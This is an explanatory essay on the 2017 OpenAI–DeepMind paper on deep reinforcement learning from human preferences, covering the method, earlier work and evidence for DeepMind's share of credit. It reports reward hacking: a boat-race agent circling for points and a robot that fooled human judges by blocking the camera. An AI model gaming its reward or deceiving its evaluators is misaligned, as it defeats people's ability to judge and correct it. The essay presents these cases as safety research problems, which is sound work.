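# DeepMind's share of credit for learning from human preferences and reward modeling

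## What is learning from human preferences, and which labs and people were involved?

Learning from human preferences is a way of training artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People compare examples of a system's behaviour, and the system learns from their choices which behaviour to produce. In June 2017 researchers at OpenAI, in San Francisco, and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which applied the method to far more complex tasks than earlier researchers had managed. OpenAI later used the method to train language models, the programs behind chatbots, including the one behind ChatGPT. When used on language models, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) describe a version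 developed at Google DeepMind that needs much less human feedback.

OpenAI and DeepMind produced the 2017 paper together, so it is unclear how much credit DeepMind deserves, or whether OpenAI alone would have produced the same results. DeepMind also built a research agenda on the method in 2018. Its central proposal, recursive reward modeling, is to use agents trained on human feedback to help people evaluate, and so train, more capable agents.

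### Reinforcement learning and the reward function

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. A program, called an agent, takes actions in an environment such as a video game and receives numbers called rewards. Training makes the actions that led to high total reward more likely. A programmer normally writes the reward function, which is the rule that produces the rewards. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent is a neural network with many layers, which can handle inputs as complicated as the image on a game screen.

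For some tasks the reward function is easy to write. Dario Amodei, who worked on safety at OpenAI, gave the examples of chess and Go in an interview with Wiblin (2017), *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. Play in these games is very complicated, but a short script can check who has won, so an agent can play millions of games and get a score for each one. The reward function is harder to write for holding a conversation, or for working as a personal assistant, who has to schedule things for an employer without passing on private information. A programmer who tried to write down everything that matters in such a job would need a very long time and would probably make an error, and a simpler rule would leave out most of what makes the job hard.

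Physical tasks raise the same difficulty. Christiano and colleagues asked how to write a reward function that uses a robot's sensor readings to score how well it cleans a table or scrambles an egg. A rough approximation is possible, but an agent can often score well on it without doing what people wanted.

The standard illustration is a boat race that Jack Clark and Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people take the goal of the game, CoastRunners, to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers trained an agent to maximise the score, assuming that it would reflect the goal of finishing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing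 its movements so that it hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

The learning algorithm had worked correctly. As Amodei pointed out to Wiblin, circling was the correct solution to the problem as the game's scoring defined it. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for getting a high score without doing what was wanted. Amodei concluded that a small change in the reward can greatly change behaviour, and that a person can read a reward function, think they understand it, and still be wrong about what an agent will do with it. DeepMind (2020) later used the boat to make the narrower point that "shaping" rewards, the extra points designers give along the way to make learning easier, can change which behaviour scores best overall.

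Agents should not be limited to doing what a person would do. In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike, then at DeepMind, compared the boat with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that no human would have made, and the move turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. AlphaGo went on to win, as its designers wanted. The boat also did something a human would not do, but it didn't finish the race, which was its designers' goal. Leike therefore wanted a better way to communicate goals while leaving agents free to find their own means of achieving them.

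### Learning the reward from people's choices

Clark and Amodei suggested several ways to stop the boat from circling. An agent could imitate human players or infer a common-sense reward from many similar games. People could also judge its behaviour directly, and a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough.

Imitation works only when a person can perform the task, and people can't easily demonstrate how to move a robot with many joints and a nonhuman body. Judging a task's result is often easier than performing the task, which Leike called the central claim behind learning from human preferences. He said he could not do a backflip but could watch a video and tell whether an agent had done one.

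An agent may need thousands of hours of practice, and people cannot watch and score all of it. Paul Christiano, a researcher who later joined OpenAI, had suggested a way around this problem in an early post, Arbital's *Efficient feedback*. His example was a system that answers questions. If it is trained on answers that people have written, it learns to answer as a human would, even where it could do better or should admit ignorance. People can instead rate the system's own answers, but they have to keep supplying new ratings as those answers change. Christiano proposed training a second program, an evaluator, to predict the ratings. The evaluator would then train the question-answering system, and both would keep learning in parallel. He was unsure whether the evaluator should produce absolute scores or comparisons between answers. Comparisons would still make sense as the answers improved,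 whereas scores would need constant adjustment. He thought the idea was straightforward but suspected that getting it to work well would be hard.

The 2017 system has the same basic structure. Its evaluator is a reward model, a neural network that stands in for the reward function (the paper's term is "reward predictor"). The agent starts by acting at random. From time to time, a person sees two short video clips of its behaviour and picks the better one. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores match the person's choices as closely as possible. The agent then learns from the reward model, which can score all of its behaviour, including the great majority that nobody has watched. As the behaviour changes, the person compares new clips and the reward model improves. A simulated robot learned to backflip this way from about 900 human judgements.

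A reward model can also be wrong if the human judgements behind it are wrong. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), Amodei, Christiano and Alex Ray described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so it appeared to be grasping the object to the person judging the clips.

### The two labs

DeepMind was the older and larger lab. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. By 2016 it had built AlphaGo and agents that learned to play Atari games from the screen, and it was probably the best-known centre of deep reinforcement learning. It also had a technical AI safety team.

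OpenAI started at the end of 2015 as a nonprofit, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman among its founders. In July 2017 it had about 55 people. Amodei told Wiblin that its research agenda was very similar to DeepMind's, with the same emphasis on reinforcement learning and a similar focus on safety. He described the safety team as himself and Christiano, with another person due in a few weeks, but later said three or four people were doing technical safety work. The 2017 paper had three DeepMind researchers, about as many people as OpenAI had working on safety, so it is hard to treat them as a minor addition, at least by headcount.

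### The people

Amodei trained as a physicist and worked on speech recognition before turning to safety. He co-led *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) while at Google Brain, a Google research group separate from DeepMind. Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, was a co-author. The paper set out five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. It covered reward hacking and what Amodei called scalable supervision, the problem that people do not have time to give feedback on everything an AI system does. Amodei presented the 2017 work as an attempt to solve these two problems. *Concrete Problems* had six authors, none of them at DeepMind, so this part of the motivation came from the people who would form the OpenAI side.

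Amodei moved to OpenAI in mid-2016, and Christiano started there full-time in 2017, with Amodei as his manager. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, Christiano led until 2021 the company's alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend.

Tom Brown's contribution to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues) counts toward OpenAI's share of the credit. The conference version lists him at Google Brain, but according to a footnote he did the work while at OpenAI. The preprint lists no employer for him.

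Geoffrey Irving was not an author. He joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and in 2018 started a larger team there to apply human feedback to language models. The dblp bibliography lists him as first author of a 2018 paper with Christiano and Amodei on debate as a safety method.

DeepMind's Leike began in theory, with a doctoral thesis under Marcus Hutter on AIXI, an idealised mathematical model of a general reinforcement learning agent that no computer could run. DeepMind's results with Atari and Go persuaded him that deep reinforcement learning was promising, and he switched to experimental work. By 2019 he led DeepMind's agent alignment team, which worked to scale up reward modeling, which means learning a reward model from a user's feedback and training an agent to maximise it. Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, and Miljan Martic were also co-authors of the 2017 paper, and they wrote DeepMind's public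 account of the work with Leike. Leike later left DeepMind for OpenAI, and Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind.

### Timeline

- **2015:** Christiano publishes his first post on training AI systems from human evaluations.
- **June 2016:** Amodei and colleagues publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.
- **December 2016:** Clark and Amodei describe the boat-race agent.
- **June 2017:** OpenAI and DeepMind release the paper on learning from human preferences.
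- **May 2018:** Irving, Christiano and Amodei propose debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges.
- **October 2018:** Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei publish experiments on iterated amplification, in which a model repeatedly gets help with hard tasks and then learns to match the helped version.
- **November 2018:** DeepMind sets out recursive reward modeling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018).
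- **September 2019:** OpenAI publishes its first results from applying RLHF to language models.
- **September 2020:** OpenAI reports using human comparisons to train models that summarise text.
- **January 2022:** OpenAI introduces InstructGPT, a set of language models that it trained with RLHF to follow instructions.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.

### What "credit" means

Asking how much credit DeepMind deserves can mean asking who had the ideas, wrote the code, ran the experiments and wrote the paper. It can also mean asking what would have been missing without DeepMind, though nobody observed what would have happened in that case. Or it can mean taking the joint result as given and asking what part of it is DeepMind's.

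These questions can have different answers. Suppose, for illustration, that each lab did half the work and that either could have produced the same paper alone in the same month. Then nothing would have been missing without DeepMind, but a fair division of credit would presumably still give each lab half, since somebody must have produced the paper. Now suppose that neither lab could have produced it alone. Then there would have been no paper without DeepMind, and the same is true of OpenAI. If each lab took credit for everything that depended on it, both would claim full credit for the same paper.

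Both labs presented the work as joint. DeepMind's post *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) introduced it on June 12, 2017 as the first results of a collaboration with OpenAI, and listed three people from each lab. OpenAI's post the next day credited "DeepMind's safety team", named the same three DeepMind researchers and said the two organisations planned to keep working together. Both posts were publicity, and both labs had reason to advertise their cooperation, but neither lab claimed the method for itself or explained who had done what. The press followed the labs' account, and in December Fortune (2017) attributed the algorithm to both teams.

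Someone who read only accounts of individual careers would think OpenAI invented RLHF. For example, Christiano's official biography from NIST, the US standards agency, says he "pioneered work on reinforcement learning from human feedback" at OpenAI. A biography is about one person, so this is weak evidence about anyone else's share. Amodei's description varied within a single interview. He mentioned to Wiblin "this recent paper that Paul and I wrote", and later, when asked what progress OpenAI had made, he named Brown and all three DeepMind authors as well.

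## What did the 2017 paper do that earlier work had not?

Researchers had been training agents from human judgements since at least 2009, so neither OpenAI nor DeepMind can take credit for the idea. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm followed "the same basic approach" as two papers by a group at Université Paris-Sud. They described their key contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning, which let them teach much more complex behaviour.

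### How the algorithm works

Three processes run at the same time: the agent learns from the reward model, a person compares clips of the agent's behaviour, and the reward model learns from those comparisons. The agent's reward therefore changes while the agent is still learning, so the researchers chose policy gradient methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms that had already worked with changing rewards.

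Each clip lasts one to two seconds. If the person prefers one clip in a pair, it gets a weight of 1 and the other gets 0. If they call the two equally good, each gets 0.5. A database stores the pair with these weights. If the person says they can't compare the clips, the system discards the pair.

The reward model gives a score to each moment of a clip, based on what the agent observed and did. Adding up these scores gives a total for the clip, R. The totals of two clips then give the probability that the person will prefer the first:

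P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Here exp(R) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power R. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to work out scores from pairwise choices. Chess ratings are similar, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one will win.

Suppose the reward model gives clip 1 a total of 2 and clip 2 a total of 1. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is then exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), or 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), which is 0.73. Totals of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between the totals. The comparisons therefore cannot determine the overall level of the rewards, so the researchers adjusted the rewards to average zero before the agent learned from them.

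Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which measures how poorly the predictions fit the person's answers. When the person prefers one clip, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 if they pick clip 2, so an unexpected answer changes the model more. The answers don't show which moment of a clip led to the choice, so the network has to learn scores for single moments that fit many choices at once.

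People also make mistakes, even when one clip is obviously better, so the researchers assumed that 10 percent of answers are random. In the example, this lowers the probability only from 0.73 to 0.71, but when the totals are far apart, it greatly reduces the effect of a single mistake. If the totals differ by 10 and the person picks the worse clip, the loss is about 10 without the assumption and about 3 with it.

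The reward model averages the predictions of an ensemble of several networks, usually three. Each network trains on its own random sample of the database, so their predictions differ somewhat. To choose what to ask, the system draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs, has each network predict which clip the person will prefer, and shows the person the pairs on which the predictions vary most. Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation. They would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be, but left that to future work.

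### What the experiments found

Most of the tests used tasks that already had a reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure the results. They also removed clues that could have revealed the goal. For example, a robot simulation normally ends when the robot falls over, so they replaced that ending with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. In the Atari games, they blacked out the score.

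For comparison, the researchers trained some agents on the true reward function and others on "synthetic" feedback, in which a program always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Contractors gave most of the human feedback, taking three to five seconds on average per comparison. Each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time.

The eight simulated robot tasks included running, swimming and balancing a pole. With 700 comparisons, agents did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, though their training was less stable. Human feedback ranged from half as efficient as synthetic feedback to equally efficient, depending on the task. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, agents did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the reward model also rewarded behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, which would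 make learning easier.

Human feedback clearly beat synthetic feedback on one robot task, Ant, in which a four-legged robot must move right. Contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The original reward function also had a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped less.

The seven Atari games were harder. The agents and the reward model received only screen images as input, and people made 5,500 comparisons per game. With synthetic feedback, agents in BeamRider and Pong matched or came close to those trained on the true score. In Seaquest and Qbert they eventually got near that level but learned more slowly, and in Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot but never reached it. In most games, human feedback worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same amount of synthetic feedback.

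Enduro, a racing game, was the exception. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely earns any points to learn from. People tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their feedback outscored one trained with a similar algorithm on the game's actual score, though DQN, DeepMind's earlier Atari algorithm, had reached comparable results.

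With human feedback, the agent never learned to finish the first level of Qbert. Christiano and colleagues thought that short clips of the game might be confusing and hard to judge. If so, this is a weakness of the method itself, because a person who sees less than two seconds of play cannot reward a move whose value only becomes clear later.

The researchers also taught three behaviours for which no reward function existed. For the best known, a backflip, a person spent less than an hour making about 900 comparisons, while the simulated robot practised for about 70 hours. OpenAI reported that writing a reward function by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars, though changes in the background confused it.

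These results are less solid than their range suggests. Each result with human feedback on the robot tasks and Atari games comes from a single run, while the other results are averages of three or five runs. The researchers themselves gave all the feedback for the three new behaviours, and one of them gave the feedback for two of the eight robot tasks.

The contractors therefore worked only on tasks that already had a reward function, and their instructions nearly stated it. For the one-legged robot Hopper, they had to choose the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, using its height as a tiebreaker. They had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it, and they received a list of good and bad events. The experiments thus showed that non-experts can convey a goal that a researcher has already put into words, but did not test whether they could teach a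 goal of their own.

### Which parts mattered, and what it cost

Christiano and colleagues then removed or changed parts of the system one at a time, using synthetic feedback. The most important result came when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

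The researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent trains, because its behaviour changes as it learns. Early clips show only a beginner's play, and a reward model trained on them captures only part of the true reward. As the agent improves at that part, it reaches situations missing from the reward model's training data, where the model's scores can be badly wrong. This is reward hacking of a learned reward model rather than a programmer's rule.

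Having people compare clips also mattered, because on the robot tasks the system would have needed many more comparisons of single frames to do as well. People needed some time to understand what was going on, so judging a very short clip took them almost as long as judging a slightly longer one. The researchers chose roughly the shortest clips for which people no longer spent most of their time working out what was happening.

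"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons instead of scores mainly because people found it easier to compare clips consistently than to score them. To check whether comparisons had other benefits, the researchers also trained a reward model on each clip's true reward instead. Comparisons worked much better than these perfect scores on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied widely in size, but neither method was consistently better on Atari. Choosing clips on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed did worse on some tasks than choosing clips at random.

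In the preprint, Christiano and colleagues also estimated the cost of training an Atari agent. Renting a computer for the day of training cost about $25. Making 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Human feedback cost about as much as computing, so reducing it further would not have saved much money.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimated that its reward model cut the human feedback needed by a factor of roughly 1,000. Taken literally, this means the same training without a reward model would have cost about $36,000 in labour for a single game. The estimate leaves out the researchers' time and any failed runs, but it supports the paper's claim to have given the first evidence that learning from preferences could be affordable in deep reinforcement learning.

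### Training agents from human judgements before 2017

Programs that learn from people's choices existed before the agents that use them. *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data* (Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh, 2007) described an algorithm that used a person's choices to learn how much they valued different items. It also selected which items to show next to help the person find a favourite quickly.

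In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) trained agents with a system called TAMER. A person watches the agent live and presses one key to approve of its behaviour and another to disapprove. TAMER learns to predict these signals, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval, even when nobody is watching. This learned model of human approval is very similar to the evaluator that Christiano later proposed in his early post.

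Knox and Stone also used untrained human teachers. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and 19 trained agents on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. At least a quarter of the teachers on each task could not program. By their third game, the Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines on average, while most other methods had barely begun to learn. Some of those methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games.

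A TAMER agent seeks only immediate approval and relies on its teacher to consider the later effects of each action. In the 2017 system, by contrast, people judge only what they see in a clip, and the agent uses reinforcement learning to work out which earlier actions lead to good clips. Christiano and colleagues also pointed out that TAMER uses ratings instead of comparisons, and that researchers had applied it only to tasks that an agent can learn far more quickly than theirs.

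The Paris group came closer to the 2017 method. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) described a loop in which an agent demonstrates a new behaviour and an expert ranks it against the best one so far. The system then updates its estimate of what the expert values and uses that estimate to choose the next behaviour. About 15 rankings were enough for Mountain Car and for a simulated cancer treatment in which the agent sets the drug dose.

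But the estimate was much simpler than a deep network. The system sorted a robot's sensor and motor readings into groups, gave each group a weight, and scored a behaviour by how much time it spent in each. A program stood in for the expert and ranked whole runs, which could last 1,000 steps in Mountain Car. Akrour and colleagues noted that an expert might dislike a run because of a few fragments, and suggested learning from fragments in future.

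In *Programming by Feedback* (2014), Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues added an allowance for human error. They assumed people make mistakes only when two behaviours are close in value, whereas the 2017 system allows for mistakes however large the difference. Their method solved small problems, such as balancing a pole or riding a simulated bicycle, in 2 to 30 interactions. They also used it to teach a small humanoid robot simple movements such as raising a hand.

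Short clips were not new in 2017 either. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) had an expert compare pairs of short clips because these are easier to judge than whole runs. The system kept a range of guesses about the behaviour the expert wanted. One method chose clips by disagreement, asking about situations in which two of these guesses led to different actions. Another picked the question likely to change the system's beliefs most. On Mountain Car, 50 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 500 random ones, but the advantage was small on two of the four problems. The 2017 results on choosing questions were similarly mixed.

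Wilson and colleagues never tested their system with people; a program that knew the right behaviour gave all the answers. Their method also required both clips in a pair to start from the same state, so it needed a simulator that could be set to any state. Christiano and colleagues had contractors compare clips that began in different states. These comparisons are harder to interpret, but they can be made with any recording of an agent's behaviour.

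The closest precursor in time is *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016), which Christiano and colleagues cited without discussing in detail. Its system repeatedly estimates what the expert values, trains the agent on that estimate with reinforcement learning, and collects new behaviour and new preferences. The agent needs no model of how its environment works. The formula that links values to preferences includes an S-shaped curve of the same kind as in the Bradley–Terry model. In outline this is the 2017 algorithm, but Wirth and colleagues used simulated preferences and small problems, and their estimate was again a weighted sum of features.

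| Work | What the judge saw | Who judged | What the system learned | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knox and Stone, 2009 | Live behaviour | Volunteers, some unable to program | Weighted sum of features | Tetris, Mountain Car |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | Whole runs | A program | Weighted sum of features | Mountain Car, simulated cancer treatment |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Short clips from the same starting point | A program | The expert's target behaviour | Four small control problems |
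| Wirth and colleagues, 2016 | Whole runs | A program | Weighted sum of features | Small control problems |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Short clips from different starting points | Contractors and the researchers | Deep neural networks | Eight robot tasks, seven Atari games |

### What was left to claim

The 2017 paper combined existing elements at a much larger scale. Others had already used short clips and non-expert teachers, but not together. The 2017 system trained deep neural networks on real people's comparisons of short clips, and used those networks to train agents that needed far more practice than anyone could watch. The continuous control problems in the Paris group's work had four degrees of freedom (quantities that can vary independently), while the 2017 robot tasks had dozens. For Atari, nobody specified which features of the screen the reward model should use.

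Using clips also reduced the human time needed per comparison. Christiano and colleagues collected about 100 times as many comparisons as the Paris group with less than ten times as much human time.

It is hard to say how difficult this step was. The Pong result suggests that attaching a deep network to the older methods would not have been enough, because feedback had to continue throughout training. This fits Christiano's early view that the idea was straightforward but hard to get working. But Christiano and colleagues admitted that a simpler reward model could have learned the reward functions of the robot tasks. Atari was therefore the real test of deep reward models, and the results there were more uneven.

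The step also fit with other research at the time. Christiano and colleagues described their work as part of a recent trend of scaling up reward learning with deep networks, and cited similar advances in learning from demonstrations. In September 2017, three months after their paper, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues presented *Deep TAMER*, a version of TAMER for tasks with much more complex inputs.

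Later accounts focus mostly on the 2017 paper. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts TAMER among the first similar approaches but treats the 2017 paper as the primary reference for RLHF. That is reasonable for a textbook about current methods, since the 2017 system is much closer to them than TAMER is. However, neither lab invented the idea of learning a reward from human judgements.

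OpenAI and DeepMind can claim credit for making the idea succeed on hard tasks and measuring how much human feedback it required. The Atari agents used a network design and training methods that DeepMind had already published, and the experiments ran through OpenAI Gym, OpenAI's software for testing agents. But these tools were public, so either lab could have used the other's without a joint project. DeepMind's share of the credit for the 2017 paper therefore depends on what Leike, Martic and Legg did for it.

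## Who contributed what to the 2017 paper?

There is no public breakdown of what Leike, Martic and Legg did. Neither the preprint nor the conference version of the paper includes a statement of who designed the method, wrote the code or ran the experiments. That leaves indirect evidence from the author list, the acknowledgements, the tools and the participants' recollections. It suggests that OpenAI led the project and that DeepMind, above all Leike, did a substantial part of the work.

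### The author list

The six authors appear in the order Christiano, Leike, Brown, Martic, Legg, Amodei. Three worked at DeepMind and three at OpenAI. In DeepMind's post, Leike and colleagues also placed Brown at OpenAI.

In machine learning, the first author has usually done the most work, and the last is often a senior researcher who supervised it. On the 2017 paper, both were at OpenAI. The authors in between usually appear in rough order of contribution, which would make Leike the second-largest contributor and the largest at DeepMind. Not all papers follow these customs, though, and these authors did not explain their order.

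Two other details support the view that Christiano led. He submitted the preprint, which the main author often does. Also, *Concrete Problems*, published a year earlier, uses asterisks to mark Amodei and Chris Olah as joint lead authors. Christiano co-wrote that paper, so he and Amodei knew how to mark a shared lead, but the 2017 paper has no such mark next to Christiano's and Leike's names.

The order may also reflect diplomacy between the labs. The names fall into three pairs, each with one person from each lab: Christiano and Leike, Brown and Martic, Legg and Amodei. OpenAI has the more prominent place in every pair, since last place usually counts for more than second to last. Two labs that each supplied a lead researcher, a second researcher and a senior figure might well arrange the names this way, even if the amounts of work did not quite match. Ranking purely by effort could also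 have produced this order, so the pattern doesn't prove that diplomacy played a part, but it is a reason not to read too much into small differences in position.

Legg's place in the author list is the hardest to interpret. He was a founder of DeepMind, and second to last would suit someone who gave advice and secured the lab's support. But he may have been more closely involved in the work. Leike told Wiblin and Harris in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (2018) that when he applied to DeepMind, its technical safety team was so small that he had interviews with all three founders.

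### The acknowledgements

Christiano and colleagues thanked nine people for reading drafts, including Jack Clark and Andrej Karpathy of OpenAI and several DeepMind researchers, among them Victoria Krakovna, Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot. Pietquin and Piot had helped write a 2016 paper on learning a reward function from scored examples of behaviour, which Christiano and colleagues cited. DeepMind therefore had relevant expertise beyond its three authors. But the readers' help was probably small, because people who contribute more than comments are normally made authors.

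Even the human feedback is hard to assign to a lab. The acknowledgements name four contractors but not the lab that hired them. Some of the feedback came from the authors, but the paper doesn't say which authors.

### How the collaboration began

Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015, and his early post on efficient feedback contained the basic design. He later said that he took it up as a project when he started full-time at OpenAI in 2017. The preprint came out on June 12, 2017, so if the project began that year, it took less than six months.

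Christiano recalled that he first considered simulating the human feedback with a program. This would have shown that an agent could learn from a practical number of judgements. Amodei, his manager, persuaded him to use real people immediately because the result would be more convincing. Without that decision, the paper would still have had its synthetic results, but no evidence that contractors could teach an agent. No public account appears to trace any other major decision about the project to a particular person.

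The story fits what Amodei told Wiblin in July 2017. Many of his colleagues at OpenAI doubted anyone could do concrete safety work yet, and he hoped *Concrete Problems* and the new paper would change their minds. He therefore had good reason to want a striking demonstration.

Christiano did not describe DeepMind's part, but that is only weak evidence that DeepMind did little. He was explaining why he had worked on human feedback, and he also left out Brown's part, even though Brown was at OpenAI.

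In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Leike said he thought that he, Christiano and Amodei had each settled on the approach independently before they joined forces. He was head of alignment at OpenAI by then, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate DeepMind's contribution, though he did have a personal stake because he was describing his own part in a method that had become famous. But he also said that many people around the world had probably invented it, and that earlier researchers had used it without deep learning.

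Work from before the project only partly supports his account. Christiano's posts show that he had reached the idea by 2015. He and Amodei wrote *Concrete Problems* together in 2016, so they are very unlikely to have formed their views completely independently. The best evidence for Leike is *Active Reinforcement Learning: Observing Rewards at a Cost*, a 2016 workshop paper he wrote with David Krueger, Owain Evans and John Salvatier. An agent that is penalized for observing its rewards must decide when the information is worth the penalty, much as the 2017 system had to use people's time sparingly. Christiano and colleagues cited the paper for a better way to choose which clips to show people, which they left to future work. Leike was already thinking about scarce feedback, but Christiano had written down something much closer to the final design.

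Neither man said who proposed working together. Both labs had reasons to collaborate even if neither needed the other's skills. Amodei told Wiblin that OpenAI's safety team also spent some time on how to get AI organisations to cooperate. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, OpenAI was working closely with DeepMind so that the labs would share safety research and not race to release technology before it was safe. Leike, Martic and Legg presented the project as an example of open and collaborative research, alongside DeepMind's role in founding the Partnership on AI, an organisation that promotes responsible uses of the technology. If the labs collaborated partly for such reasons, their collaboration is weaker evidence that either depended on the other.

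The paper also came at the start of the two labs' joint work. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that they had only just begun to collaborate on technical safety, that follow-up work was under way, and that he hoped the labs would work together more closely.

### What the participants said about the work

The interview with Wiblin and Harris is the closest thing to a description of the project from DeepMind's side. Leike said "we" throughout, without separating the labs, but he knew the experiments in detail. He explained why the reward model fails when people stop giving feedback, and mentioned that the team had asked for less feedback as training went on. According to the paper's appendix, the rate at which people answered questions fell by about half when the number of training steps doubled. Leike also knew what the team had not tried, such as a separate mechanism for detecting unfamiliar behaviour.

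Leike's knowledge of all this suggests that he was closely involved, since someone who had only lent their name to the project would probably not have known it. It is weaker evidence that he ran the experiments himself, because a co-author could have learned it from drafts and meetings.

He also said that research engineers at DeepMind usually worked with researchers on the implementation, which gave the researchers more time for conceptual questions. He spent his own days reading papers, talking to other researchers, planning next steps and discussing the implementation with engineers. He had also only recently moved from theory to experiments. If the 2017 project followed this pattern, someone other than Leike wrote much of the code that DeepMind contributed. Martic is the obvious candidate, but this is a guess, since he does not seem to have published an account of his role.

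In 2019 Leike told the Future of Life Institute that "we" had been building prototypes for reward modeling "for a number of years". He was speaking as the leader of a DeepMind team, so the remark suggests that DeepMind had its own working systems from about the time of the joint project. But he said this two and a half years after the paper, and he might have been referring only to DeepMind's later experiments.

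The project's success surprised people at both labs. Leike told 80,000 Hours that he had initially thought they would probably not get the method to work so well in the time they had. Christiano also recalled that it went surprisingly well. This suggests the work was not routine, although Leike was listing reasons for optimism about AI safety, which may have given him a reason to emphasize his surprise. Neither said who had overcome the difficulties.

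The labs' announcements give some evidence of which experiments each lab could run. In OpenAI's post, Amodei, Christiano and Ray described two experiments that are not among the paper's main results: the grasping robot that fooled its judges, and the backflip with a hand-written reward function. They stopped the robot's trick by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth. So OpenAI had a working version of the system and could apply it to new robot tasks. Ray was not an author of the paper, which suggests that people at OpenAI other than its three authors also worked on the method.

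OpenAI's and DeepMind's announcements both included robots and Atari games, so they don't show that OpenAI handled the robots and DeepMind the Atari games, where it had the most experience. In DeepMind's post, Leike, Martic and Legg used endless rallies in Pong as their example of failure, but that example comes from the joint paper.

### Where the tools came from

The researchers built the system largely from existing tools, and DeepMind had created more of those for the Atari experiments than OpenAI had.

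| Tool | Use in the 2017 paper | Origin, with the year of the paper cited |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | Training the Atari agents | DeepMind, 2016 |
| The choice of seven Atari games | Testing the method | DeepMind, 2013 |
| DQN | Comparison on Enduro | DeepMind, 2015 |
| TRPO | Training the simulated robots | University of California, Berkeley, 2015 |
| OpenAI Gym | Connecting agents to the games and robots | OpenAI, 2016 |
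| Arcade Learning Environment | Running the Atari games | University of Alberta, 2013 |
| MuJoCo | Simulating the robots | University of Washington, 2012 |
| TensorFlow | Building the neural networks | Google, 2016 |

A2C and TRPO are the two reinforcement learning algorithms. A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains an agent to choose actions and to estimate how well it is likely to do. It makes an action more likely if the outcome was better than the estimate. TRPO (trust region policy optimization) limits how far each round of training can change the agent's behaviour.

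TRPO's first author, John Schulman, was at OpenAI by 2016, but he and his colleagues published the algorithm before OpenAI existed. DeepMind deserves no credit here for MuJoCo, because it bought the tool in 2021, four years after the joint paper. Marc Bellemare and Joel Veness, two creators of the Arcade Learning Environment, developed it before joining DeepMind.

These tools are little evidence of who did the work in 2017. Of the six authors, only Legg had helped write any of the papers behind them. That was the DQN paper, and the researchers used DQN only for comparison. They also changed little in the two learning algorithms, keeping settings that already worked on ordinary tasks and adjusting only TRPO's entropy bonus, which encourages an agent to vary its actions. TRPO normally keeps an agent exploring by limiting each update, but that may not be enough when the reward keeps changing.

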